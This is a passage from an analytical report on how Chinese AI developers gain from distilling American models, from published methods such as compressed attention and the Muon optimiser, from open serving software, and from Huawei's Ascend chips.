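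In response to the memorandum, China's embassy in Washington said it opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies" and valued intellectual property. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign* that DeepSeek did not immediately answer CNN's request for comment. At a meeting with American officials in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, in The Straits Times). Fortune (2026) noted, alongside Anthropic's complaint, that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a copyright case over its own training data.

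Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations, but those records are private. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by SCSP, a Washington think tank that favours a firm response, cautions that the counts come from the provider and have not been independently verified. The counts also do not show how many answers were kept after filtering or how much those answers improved any model. Toner finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but thinks it is unclear from public information how much they benefit. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap was narrowing, but two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this.

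Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that both universities and companies had trained models on the outputs of existing ones. In 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and trained a Qwen model on them. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that the practice is ordinary, but they cover modest projects and provide little evidence of how Chinese companies made their best models.

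The models' behaviour is weaker evidence. Kotasthane and colleagues note that Kimi K3 has identified itself as Claude, but a model could learn to do that from web pages that contain Claude's answers, as V3-Base may have done with OpenAI's. They also cite a finding that Kimi K2 resembles Claude Sonnet 4.5 in agent tasks more closely than some Claude models resemble one another, which is harder to attribute to web pages. But the original Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, two months before Sonnet 4.5, so it cannot have been trained on that model's outputs. A later version of K2, an earlier Claude model or similar training methods could explain the similarity.

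### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Early research on distillation from closed models was discouraging. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed by the results at first, but closer tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. They improved on tasks that the training examples covered well and hardly at all on others. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more from better base models than from imitation.

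Reasoning traces transfer more ability. In 2025, Dacheng Li and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 long worked solutions, and its AIME score rose by 40 points to 56.7%. Training on solutions with wrong final answers instead lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points. The model seems to have learned mainly how to work through a problem, check its steps and try again, and to have applied this to mathematics it had already learned in pre-training. DeepSeek trained a model of the same size and family on about 47 times as many examples, and it scored another 16 points higher. The two experiments differ in other ways, but they suggest that the first examples help far more than later ones. A developer accused of using 151 million exchanges may therefore have gained much less than ten times as much as one accused of using 15 million.

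Distillation lets a developer shorten or skip parts of training, mainly data preparation, but as Toner points out, it cannot copy a whole model. The student model still gets most of its knowledge from its own pre-training, and a small student can store fewer rare facts than a large teacher.

A model trained on another model's outputs can surpass it if the developer adds something those outputs did not supply. Nvidia found that fine-tuning Llama-Nemotron Ultra on answers from DeepSeek's R1 brought it close to R1 but not past it. After reinforcement learning that took about 140,000 H100-hours, the model scored 76.0% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, against R1's 71.5%. Turning DeepSeek's base model into R1 cost $294,000, or about 147,000 chip-hours at the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed. Nvidia thus needed roughly as much computing power to pass R1 as DeepSeek had used for that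 step, so at that point distillation no longer saved much.

Catching up with one published model is also easier than catching up with the frontier. A developer cannot learn from a closed model until it can query that model, and by then the model's owner has usually begun work on the next one. Querying can begin soon after release. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Filtering the answers and training on them still take time. Developers can also lose access, and Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced new safeguards against distillation in October 2026.

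Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. In the first version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek called distillation economical and effective, but expected that going beyond the current limits would still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Both need the chips that export controls make scarce.

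## Published methods and research on shared base models

Better methods let a developer train or run a stronger model on the same chips. Chinese developers publish many of their methods in technical reports, which usually credit earlier work. Readers can therefore trace a method from one company's release to a competitor's next model and check whether wide use helped the method spread.

### DeepSeek's design in Kimi K2

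Moonshot AI modelled Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report, calls the two designs "similar" and lists the differences.

One of the methods Moonshot adopted is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, published in May 2024, which saves memory. In attention, a language model draws on the earlier tokens of a text to process the current one. The computer stores two lists of numbers for every token in every layer, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Each layer runs attention many times in parallel, in units called heads, and the stored lists take up a lot of memory in a long session. DeepSeek's method stores a single compressed list of 576 numbers per token and layer, from which each head works out what it needs. A common alternative, in which the heads share keys and values in eight groups, stores 2,048 numbers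 per token and layer.

A session of 128,000 tokens on a 61-layer model like V3 or K2 takes up about 9 gigabytes of memory with DeepSeek's method and 32 with the alternative, at two bytes per number. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, part of which has to hold the model's weights. The saving is especially useful in China because the export controls also cover high-bandwidth memory.

Moonshot also adopted DeepSeek's version of the mixture-of-experts design. This design divides most of a model's weights into blocks called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. V3 uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer at a time, so it needs only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token. Moonshot raised the number of experts to 384 and still used 8. In its tests, using one expert in 48 rather than one in 32 cut the computation needed for the same quality by about 13%.

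Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads, from 128 to 64. Keeping 128 heads would have raised the computation for each token by 83% at a context length of 128,000 tokens, and reduced the model's error by only 0.5% to 1.2%. K2 came out in July 2025, seven months after V3 and 14 months after DeepSeek first described its attention method.

These choices have since spread beyond China. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from South Korea's SK Telecom, describes a 688-billion-parameter model that combines DeepSeek's compressed attention, Moonshot's choice of 64 attention heads, and a refinement from Alibaba's Qwen team.

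### Sparse attention in GLM-5

In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, released in September 2025, adds a small scorer that uses little compute to rank the earlier tokens by likely relevance. The model then applies full attention only to the highest-ranked tokens, 2,048 in DeepSeek's first version. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is about one in 64 of the earlier tokens.

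Z.ai used the method in GLM-5 less than five months later. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the method reduces attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The reduction is much smaller than a factor of 64 partly because the scorer still has to process every earlier token.

Z.ai started from its own base model and used none of DeepSeek's weights. It trained the scorer on about 3 billion tokens, then trained the whole model on another 20 billion so that the model could adjust. DeepSeek had used 944 billion tokens for the same conversion. Z.ai calls sparse attention "lossless by construction", which is too strong for a method that ignores most of the text. In its own comparison at 128,000 tokens, the sparse version gained 6.3 points on one question-answering test and lost 3.3 on another. Overall, the two versions performed about equally well, which is a good result because the sparse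 version does half the work.

Published methods don't always work well together. GLM-5 also uses DeepSeek's compressed attention, but in Z.ai's experiments this performed worse than ordinary attention when combined with Muon, a newer training method. A score on a set of difficult reasoning problems fell from 53.3 to 48.9. Z.ai recovered most of the loss by applying Muon to each attention head separately. It also changed the size and number of the heads, because DeepSeek had chosen them to suit the H800, the chip Nvidia made for China. Copying a method can therefore require a lot of experimental work, and some design choices are less useful to a developer with different chips.

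### The Muon optimiser at Moonshot and DeepSeek

The optimiser is the rule that determines how each step of training changes a model's weights. Most developers have long used AdamW, which sets the step for every weight separately. In late 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan and several collaborators published Muon, which treats a layer's weights as a table and adjusts the step for the whole table at once. A raw step is typically strong in a few directions and weak in most others. Muon makes it about equally strong in all of them, so the model learns more from the weaker patterns. It does so by repeating a short calculation, whose effect on the strength x of each direction is:

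new x = 3.4445x − 4.775x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Suppose one direction starts at 0.995 and another at a tenth of that. After the usual five rounds, both are at about 0.7.

Jordan had tested Muon on small models. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that its advantage shrank as models and datasets grew, because some weights became too large. The team, mostly from Moonshot, added a rule that pulls every weight slightly towards zero and adjusted the step size to the shape of each table of weights. With these changes, Muon matched AdamW's results using about 52% of the computation and half the additional memory. Moonshot published the code and a small model, Moonlight.

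When Moonshot trained a 53-billion-parameter test model with Muon, some attention scores rose above 1,000, which can ruin a training run. For Kimi K2, the company therefore added a rule that shrinks the responsible weights whenever a score passes 100. It then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with no sudden jumps in error.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek credits Jordan and Moonshot for the optimiser it used on most of its new model. It kept Moonshot's two additions, increased the calculation from five rounds to ten, and dropped the rule for large attention scores because V4's attention design already prevents them.

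| Method | First published | Later model | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 months |
| V3's mixture-of-experts design | DeepSeek, December 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7 months |
| Sparse attention | DeepSeek, September 2025 | GLM-5, February 2026 | Under 5 months |
| Muon for large models | Moonshot, February 2025 | DeepSeek-V4, by June 2026 | Up to 16 months |

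Other researchers disagree about how much Muon saves. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimizer needs 48% to 52% of AdamW's computation, in line with Moonshot's result. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) finds that it needs only 10% to 15% fewer tokens. *AdaMuon* (2025) tests a new variant on a small Qwen model, and its results imply that ordinary Muon cut training time on that model by about 29%. A carefully tuned AdamW leaves less room for improvement, which may explain part of the difference.

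The disagreement affects any estimate of how far methods can replace chips. K2's pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula, or 2.1 million hours of H100 time. AdamW would have needed another 1.9 million hours by Moonshot's figure, but between 230,000 and 370,000 by the lowest estimate.

### What papers, weights and use each contribute

None of these transfers required the original model's weights; a detailed paper, sometimes with example code, was enough. Moonshot trained K2 from random values, Z.ai converted its own base model, and DeepSeek applied Muon to its own design. DeepSeek could have published the same papers and kept its weights private. The transfers also did not depend on how many people used the models, although a popular model probably makes other developers read its technical report more carefully.

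Publishing the weights also lets outsiders change or test a large model that they could never afford to train. In *SparDA* (2026), researchers left all the weights of GLM-5.1, a model with 754 billion parameters, unchanged and trained a small addition that predicts which tokens the next layer will need. They could not have done this with only a paper about GLM-5.1.

*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports a similar experiment on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4. The researchers had the model declare which parts of a text it needed, so that the sparse-attention scorer could skip the rest. Accuracy on their test rose from 79.1% to 82.1%, and the scorer processed less than half as many positions per step. But the model took so many more steps that the total number of positions processed rose by 28%. DeepSeek would have to solve that problem before the method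 could reduce the number of chips it needs.

Outside research also uses computing power that the developer doesn't have to provide. The V4-Flash experiment ran on two Nvidia B200s, Blackwell chips that Chinese companies can't legally buy. For *Complex KDA* (2026), European academics used publicly funded supercomputers in Italy, Germany, Portugal and Spain to study and extend one of Moonshot's attention methods. Such experiments help a company that is short of chips, but the company doesn't choose what they study, and its competitors can read the results the same day it does.

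### Qwen in scientific papers

Wide use could increase the amount of research on shared base models. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found about 157,000 from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models rather than only mentioning them. Papers that used one model family were mostly applied work, such as sorting texts, while those that used several included more research on AI itself.

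| Model family | Share of papers using one family, 2026 | Share of papers using several, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Kimi | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

GPT's share of single-family papers was 80.9% in 2023, so researchers have switched models quickly. Much of the growth comes from China. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, against 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. The programs that sorted the papers made some mistakes, and because of publication delays, the figures reflect choices researchers made months earlier.

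Researchers test more ideas on Qwen than on any other open model, which may be partly because its smaller versions fit on a university's chips. Alibaba should therefore gain most from this research if use is what matters. But the methods that spread furthest between companies came from DeepSeek and Moonshot. DeepSeek adopted Moonshot's version of Muon, even though hardly any papers that studied a single model family used Moonshot's Kimi. For these methods, the quality of a developer's own published research seems to have mattered far more than how often other people studied its models.

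### Random rewards and misleading results

If researchers test new training methods mainly on Qwen, they will tend to keep the ones that suit Qwen. That could give Alibaba an advantage no competitor shares, though a 2025 experiment shows why the advantage may be small.

Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with reinforcement learning. Besides rewarding correct answers, they tried rewarding wrong ones and giving rewards at random. They measured the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

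| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| For correct answers | 29.1 |
| For a particular set of wrong answers | 24.1 |
| At random | 21.4 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from it. Llama and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, generally gained little or nothing from such rewards. Shao and colleagues traced most of Qwen's gain to a habit from pre-training. Qwen often solved problems by writing out a computer program without running it, and its answers were more accurate when it wrote one. The reinforcement learning algorithm limits how far each step can change the model, in a way that favours whatever the model already does most. Even with random rewards, this bias raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to over 90%.

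Later that year, Mingqi Wu and colleagues proposed another explanation, that the MATH-500 problems may have been in the same Qwen model's training data. Given the first 60% of a problem, the model could complete the text word for word more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. The two explanations are compatible, since training might strengthen both a useful habit and access to memorised answers.

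In either case, a researcher who tested a new method only on this model could have reported a 20-point gain from a method that taught the model nothing. Alibaba would gain little by adopting such a method, because the effect came from the existing behavior and training data of one version of Qwen, which the next version may not share. Testing on several model families would reveal the problem, and most papers on AI itself now include more than one. But researchers can still develop a method on Qwen and use the other models only for comparison.

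### What derivatives contain

Derivatives of open-weight models are another possible source of improvements, but the base model's developer can rarely use their weights directly. Changes to Qwen3's weights work only with the rest of Qwen3's weights, so the developer can't transfer them to a new model that starts from random values and may have a different structure. The developer can reuse the data or method behind a derivative, if published, or use the derivative to generate training examples.

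Longpre and colleagues recorded how developers had made the most popular models on Hugging Face. Their figures are shares of 2025 downloads and include image and speech models, but they give an idea of what people do with published weights.

| Kind of change | Share of downloads | What a base developer might reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Compression to fewer bits per weight | 12.2% | The compression method; the copy contains no new knowledge |
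| Fine-tuning of a small set of weights | 8.8% | Data and method, where published |
| Merging two or more models | 1.3% | Evidence about which abilities combine well |

Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models account for more than 22% of recent downloads. Their work makes models easier to run, but base-model developers learn little from it about training better ones. Published training data is also becoming rarer, with models that make it available falling from 79% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

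Nobody seems to have counted the derivatives that contain something a base developer could reuse. The share is probably very small, but if even one in a thousand of Qwen's more than 100,000 derivatives included a valuable new dataset or method, that would be about a hundred useful derivatives. Alibaba would still have to find them, and other developers could find them too.

### Outside work in new models

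The technical reports do contain clear cases of developers adopting outside research. Besides Muon, DeepSeek lists several methods from other organisations in *DeepSeek-V4*. One, which it credits partly to OpenAI, lets an attention head draw on almost nothing when no earlier token is relevant. Another, hyper-connections, came from researchers at ByteDance and gives information several parallel paths through the layers instead of one. DeepSeek found that hyper-connections often made training unstable in models with many layers, so it restricted how the paths mix so that a signal can't grow as it passes from layer to layer.

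Moonshot likewise took a method from SwallowMath, a Japanese academic project that rewrote mathematical texts as study notes to make better training data. The project published the method about two months before Moonshot released K2. Its researchers used Llama for the rewriting, so in this case the use of an American open-weight model helped a Chinese developer.

These examples show that outside research matters, but they are weak evidence that wide use of a company's models helps that company. The researchers didn't develop the methods on DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models, and would probably have published them even if neither company had released weights.

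Muon comes closer to completing a loop. Moonshot tested its version of Muon on Moonlight, a model with a scaled-down DeepSeek-V3 architecture, and DeepSeek then used the result in V4. This took up to 18 months from the release of V3. It involved two companies reading each other's papers and would have worked much the same way with very few users.

### American laboratories read the same papers

American researchers quickly took up Moonshot's work on Muon. Within about two months, a Microsoft team calculated in *Dion* (2025) that Moonshot's program would repeat some calculations in a training run as large as that of Meta's Llama 3 405B, and proposed an alternative. Nvidia later tested Muon on two of its own designs, with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW on both. Arcee, an American developer of open-weight models,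 cites Muon and two of Moonshot's papers in its *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

These organisations publish some of their own work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose far less about how they build their best models, so a Chinese developer can't learn from those models in the same way. Outsiders also can't tell whether closed laboratories have adopted Chinese methods. Jordan joined OpenAI after publishing Muon, so the company would have known about the method without Moonshot.

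An efficiency gain that everyone can use does not close a gap in computing power. Grok 4 took about 33 times as many operations to train as Qwen3-Max. If a new method makes each operation twice as effective for both developers, the ratio is still 33 to 1. Both models improve, and h rises along with g in the feedback calculation.

The result is different if the closed American laboratories already had methods as good as the published ones. They would then gain little from publication, while Chinese developers would learn from one another what those laboratories had worked out in private. This is plausible for at least some methods, since the closed laboratories have large research staffs and far more chips for experiments. In that case, open publication would help Chinese developers narrow the gap, but only until their methods matched the unpublished ones.

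Sharing also lets Chinese developers avoid repeating one another's experiments, which partly addresses Liang's complaint that too many companies are doing the same work with too few chips. By the usual formula, DeepSeek's conversion to sparse attention took roughly 145,000 H100-hours, while Z.ai's took about 3,800. Z.ai also avoided much of the experimentation needed to find out whether the method would work in a large model.

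## Software that runs the models, and Chinese chips

Good software can partly make up for missing chips. Raising utilisation from 10% to 30%, for example, cuts the number of chips needed to serve a model by two-thirds. Wide use could improve this software. Outside engineers may speed up a popular model for their own purposes, and Chinese chipmakers may adapt their chips to models that anyone can download.

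### From a model to a chip

Researchers write a model in a training framework, usually PyTorch, as a series of operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. For each operation, the chip runs a small program called a kernel, which determines when to fetch numbers from memory and which part of the chip works on them. Two kernels can give the same result at very different speeds. A compiler translates kernels into the chip's own instructions and can merge several into one, so the chip accesses memory less often.

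To answer users, a company also needs a serving engine, which groups requests from many users, tracks each session and divides the work among chips. Two of the most widely used, vLLM and SGLang, are open source. Training demands more of the software, which has to calculate a change to every weight, keep thousands of chips synchronized and restart the run when a chip fails. Software that serves a model well may therefore be unable to train it.

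Nvidia's version of the lower layers is CUDA, a programming platform for its own chips that it has offered since 2007, with compilers and libraries of ready-made kernels. Most PyTorch code runs on other chips with few changes, but the CUDA kernels underneath it do not. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite code, rebuild tools and prove that everything works at scale, as Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?* points out. Researchers tend to write new methods for CUDA first, which gives companies another reason to stay with Nvidia.

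Poor software can make a good chip almost useless, but a strong team can fix much of the problem in weeks. AMD, an American company whose chips are in the same class as Nvidia's, is an example. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, and *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked how fast the larger version, V4-Pro, ran on different chips. It worked well on most Nvidia chips from the first day. On AMD's MI355X, each user at first got one or two tokens a second, slower than most people read. AMD's engineers then replaced slow general-purpose code with dedicated kernels, and within a month the same chip ran the model more than 100 times as fast.

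### How outside engineers sped up DeepSeek's models

In February 2025, DeepSeek published several of the programs it used to run V3 and R1. The SGLang team used them to rebuild DeepSeek's serving system on 96 H100s (LMSYS, *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism*, 2025).

The rebuilt system uses separate machines for reading a request and for writing the answer. Reading takes a lot of calculation, while writing depends more on how fast the chips can move data from memory. On shared machines, each new request would interrupt answers already in progress.

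The system also spreads each layer's 256 experts over many chips, up to 72 when the model is writing. Each chip then holds fewer weights, which leaves memory for about four times as many user sessions at once. DeepSeek's DeepEP program sends each token to the chips that hold its experts. Another program, EPLB, copies the busiest experts onto additional chips, because otherwise all the chips have to wait for the most heavily loaded one. While one group of tokens travels between chips, the chips work on another group.

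With these changes, a machine with eight H100s generated about 22,300 tokens a second, roughly five times as many as with a simpler method that splits each layer across all the chips. By the earlier formula for inference, utilisation rose from about 4% to 21%.

LMSYS put the cost of running DeepSeek's model at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's price. That implies each chip rents for $2 an hour or less and is never idle. At $3 an hour, the cost would be $0.30 to $0.40, still less than half of what DeepSeek charged.

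DeepSeek gained little from this work because its own system was already slightly faster. In tests that partly simulated real conditions, SGLang came within 5.6% of DeepSeek's published speed for reading prompts and 6.6% for writing responses. Hosting companies benefited most, because they could now run DeepSeek's models cheaply enough to undercut DeepSeek. Lower prices probably increased use of the models, but they also drew users away from DeepSeek's own service, the only one where it could record requests.

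Competitors gained too. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) applied the same approach to Moonshot AI's model on 128 H200s in July 2025, the month the model came out. Two months later, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reported that Nvidia's newer GB200 processed input 3.8 times as fast per chip as the H100 and generated output 4.8 times as fast. AMD later used DeepSeek's R1 to compete with Nvidia. In LMSYS's *Win on TCO* (2026), AMD's MI355X ran R1 at a 5% lower cost than Nvidia's B200 using Nvidia's own serving engine, though only at certain speeds.

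V4 attracted the same kind of effort. Shan and colleagues measured a rise in vLLM's output on the B200 from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt of power in about six weeks, from software changes alone. Outsiders also repaired Nvidia's serving engine, which could handle only the layer width of the smaller V4-Flash. After Nvidia's engineers removed the check that produced an error message, the engine ran V4-Pro but gave corrupted answers. SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Shan works, found and fixed the fault. Investors now pay for much of this seemingly free labour, since the teams behind vLLM and SGLang have each founded a company and raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

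Outside China, wide use of Chinese models has mostly improved software for American chips. Chinese companies cannot legally buy the GB200 or the B200, so kernels for those chips do not help them serve or train models in China. They can reuse the parts of the software that do not depend on a particular chip, such as better ways of scheduling requests. DeepSeek has benefited in this way. It said in April 2025 that it had built its own engine on an early version of the open-source vLLM. But vLLM predates the popularity of DeepSeek's models, so that benefit did not come from their use.

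### Chinese chipmakers and published weights

Huawei's software has the same layers as Nvidia's. CANN takes the place of CUDA, and MindSpore is Huawei's training framework. *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models* (Tan, 2025) presents a Huawei serving engine that is based on vLLM and runs on top of both. Huawei's software therefore benefits from the open serving engines too.

Published weights let a chipmaker test and tune its software on a complete model without asking the developer. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, count this among the reasons Beijing supports open release. A chipmaker can reuse its tuning work if several developers use a similar design, as Moonshot and Z.ai do with parts of DeepSeek's. Xiao (2025), in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod*, describes a single system of 384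 Ascend 910C chips that serves models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax. A plug-in called vLLM Ascend runs vLLM on Ascend chips, and its *Release note* lists features made for DeepSeek's compressed attention.

Huawei quickly caught up with Nvidia in supporting DeepSeek's models on release day. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software ran them properly on the first day. With V4, Huawei's did too, and DeepSeek served part of its own traffic from Ascend chips from the start. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese chipmakers Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads also adapted their chips to V4 on the day of release. Such announcements show only that a model runs, not how fast, so AMD could have made the same claim about V4 at two tokens a second.

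First-day support is also weak evidence that publishing weights helps chipmakers. Writing and tuning kernels for a new design like V4's takes more than a few hours, so Huawei almost certainly worked with DeepSeek before the release. The two companies could have done the same for a closed model. Published weights matter more for chipmakers without such a partnership, and for improvements that outsiders make later.

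### CANN and TileLang

Huawei began to open-source CANN in August 2025 to attract outside programmers. Porting a kernel from Nvidia's chips to CANN takes more than translating the code, because Ascend chips are built differently. Ascend chips have one kind of core for multiplying tables of numbers and another for simpler steps such as adding or rounding. A good kernel has to keep both busy, and the best way to divide the work between them varies by operation.

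TileLang, an open-source language for writing kernels, makes this easier. A CUDA programmer specifies how thousands of small threads on an Nvidia chip share the work, while a TileLang programmer describes the calculation as operations on blocks of numbers, called tiles, such as loading a tile, multiplying it by another and storing the result. A compiler for each type of chip then fills in most of the details. DeepSeek has used TileLang for some of its kernels since 2025, and LMSYS (2026) lists a TileLang kernel among those that SGLang used to run V4 on release day. TileLang is also useful on Nvidia chips, so a developer can adopt it without first deciding to stop using them.

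On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released support for Huawei's Ascend chips in TileLang and several of its own libraries. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the release as part of a trade. Huawei needs a leading AI laboratory to prove its chips, and DeepSeek cannot buy enough computing power. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek published separate Ascend versions of DeepEP and of DeepGEMM, its library for multiplying tables of numbers. This suggests that a common language like TileLang does not yet remove the need to tune important kernels for each chip.

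### Speed on Ascend chips

In December 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the system already handles substantial traffic. Over two hours, users waited a median of 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second. The average request contained 98,000 input tokens, but the wait was short because DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of them.

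A user would notice little difference from a service on Nvidia chips. But these numbers, which come from DeepSeek, measure how fast one user gets an answer, while the cost depends on how many users each chip can serve at once.

Independent measurements are scarce. In June, Shan and colleagues examined a record of V4-Flash running on 16 Ascend chips and found that Huawei had arranged for much of the communication between chips to happen during calculation, as good Nvidia software does. They promised to compare the chips directly with the H200 and B200 in a later article. In October, Shan and Patel tested an Ascend 950PR themselves, measuring, for example, how long its cores wait for data from memory. Such tests help programmers write faster kernels but do not measure the cost of serving a model.

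In the most detailed comparison, *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that one Nvidia GB300 can serve about as many tokens as three Ascend 950DTs. For training, which needs faster processors and connections, it estimates that one GB300 is equivalent to eight to ten 950DTs.

Even so, inference on Ascend chips can help a Chinese developer reach the frontier. If DeepSeek serves its users from Huawei hardware, it can keep its Nvidia chips for training. Reinforcement learning is also mostly inference, because the model spends far more time attempting problems than updating its weights. Cunningham estimates that the 16,000 Huawei chips mentioned in the leaked transcript of DeepSeek's investor meeting could plausibly handle both its current traffic and much of its reinforcement learning. However, engineers at DeepSeek and Huawei did most of this work on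 Ascend software, and they would have needed to do it even if few people outside China used the models.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

Several companies report training large models on Chinese chips, and nearly all the evidence comes from the companies or their partners.

| Model | Training on Chinese chips | Chips | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | All of it | 8,192 Ascend | Huawei |
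| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | All of it | About 6,000 Ascend | Huawei |
| GLM-Image, an image model (2026) | All of it | Ascend, number unknown | Z.ai |
| LongCat 2.0 (2026) | Pre-training | More than 50,000, maker not named | Meituan |
| DeepSeek V4 (2026) | An unspecified part | Ascend, number unknown | Huawei |
| DeepSeek V4, further trained by another team (2026) | Fine-tuning of all weights | About 1,000 Ascend 910C | Shenzhen government |

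LongCat 2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, is the strongest case. Cunningham estimates that its training took about 10²⁵ operations, two-thirds as many as Qwen3-Max and a fiftieth as many as Grok 4. At the 30% utilisation that Huawei reported for Pangu, the run would have taken 50,000 chips about 33 days. Meituan says it finished the run without having to return to an earlier version of the model, which would be impressive on so many chips, but nobody outside the company can check this.

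Even the type of chip is uncertain. Cunningham rules out the Ascend 910C, which has 128 gigabytes of memory, because Meituan reported less memory per accelerator than the 80 gigabytes of an Nvidia H800. But a 910C contains two processors with 64 gigabytes each, and software usually lists them as separate devices. Meituan also groups up to 48 machines into one unit, the same number as in Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which uses 910Cs. If Meituan counted each processor as an accelerator, it may have used about 25,000 910Cs.

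LongCat performs well below the frontier. Cunningham places it near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models. The gap may be due more to Meituan's data and experience than to the chips, but it is still unclear whether anyone can train a frontier model on such chips.

The work on V4 is smaller. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the team adjusted every weight in the model, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) is the technical paper on training the V4 family this way. Full training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with 1.6 trillion weights needs about 26 terabytes, a fifth of what a thousand 910Cs have. Training it tests whether the software can divide up a very large model. But at the efficiency Cunningham assumes for LongCat, a thousand 910Cs would need more than two years to pre-train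 such a model. The team needed published weights to do this work, so in this case open release did help develop training software for Chinese chips.

In the best-known failure, reported by the Financial Times in August 2025, DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) found much the same division across the industry ten months later, with Chinese chips succeeding at inference but struggling with training.

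Huawei did not say in its statement about V4 which part of the training had used its chips, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. Cunningham finds no proof that they were used for pre-training, and thinks that DeepSeek and Moonshot still keep Nvidia chips for their most important runs. DeepSeek reportedly plans to switch in 2027, with the Ascend 950 as the main training chip for its next major model, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. If that run succeeds, it will be much better evidence that Huawei's chips can train a major model than any announcement so far.

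### Do the controls build a rival to CUDA?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that they do. In April 2026, before V4 appeared, he said on a podcast that a DeepSeek model arriving on Huawei's chips first would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". He reasons that Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia chips write their software for Huawei's. In his view, their models then run best on Chinese chips, and because people all over the world use those models, demand for the chips spreads too.

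The first step has largely happened. DeepSeek has invested substantially in Ascend software, and that work will remain useful if the controls end. Liang reportedly told investors that Chinese products were rapidly dismantling the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA. Cheung and Wang add that Washington can restrict chips but has no influence over the software developed for Chinese ones.

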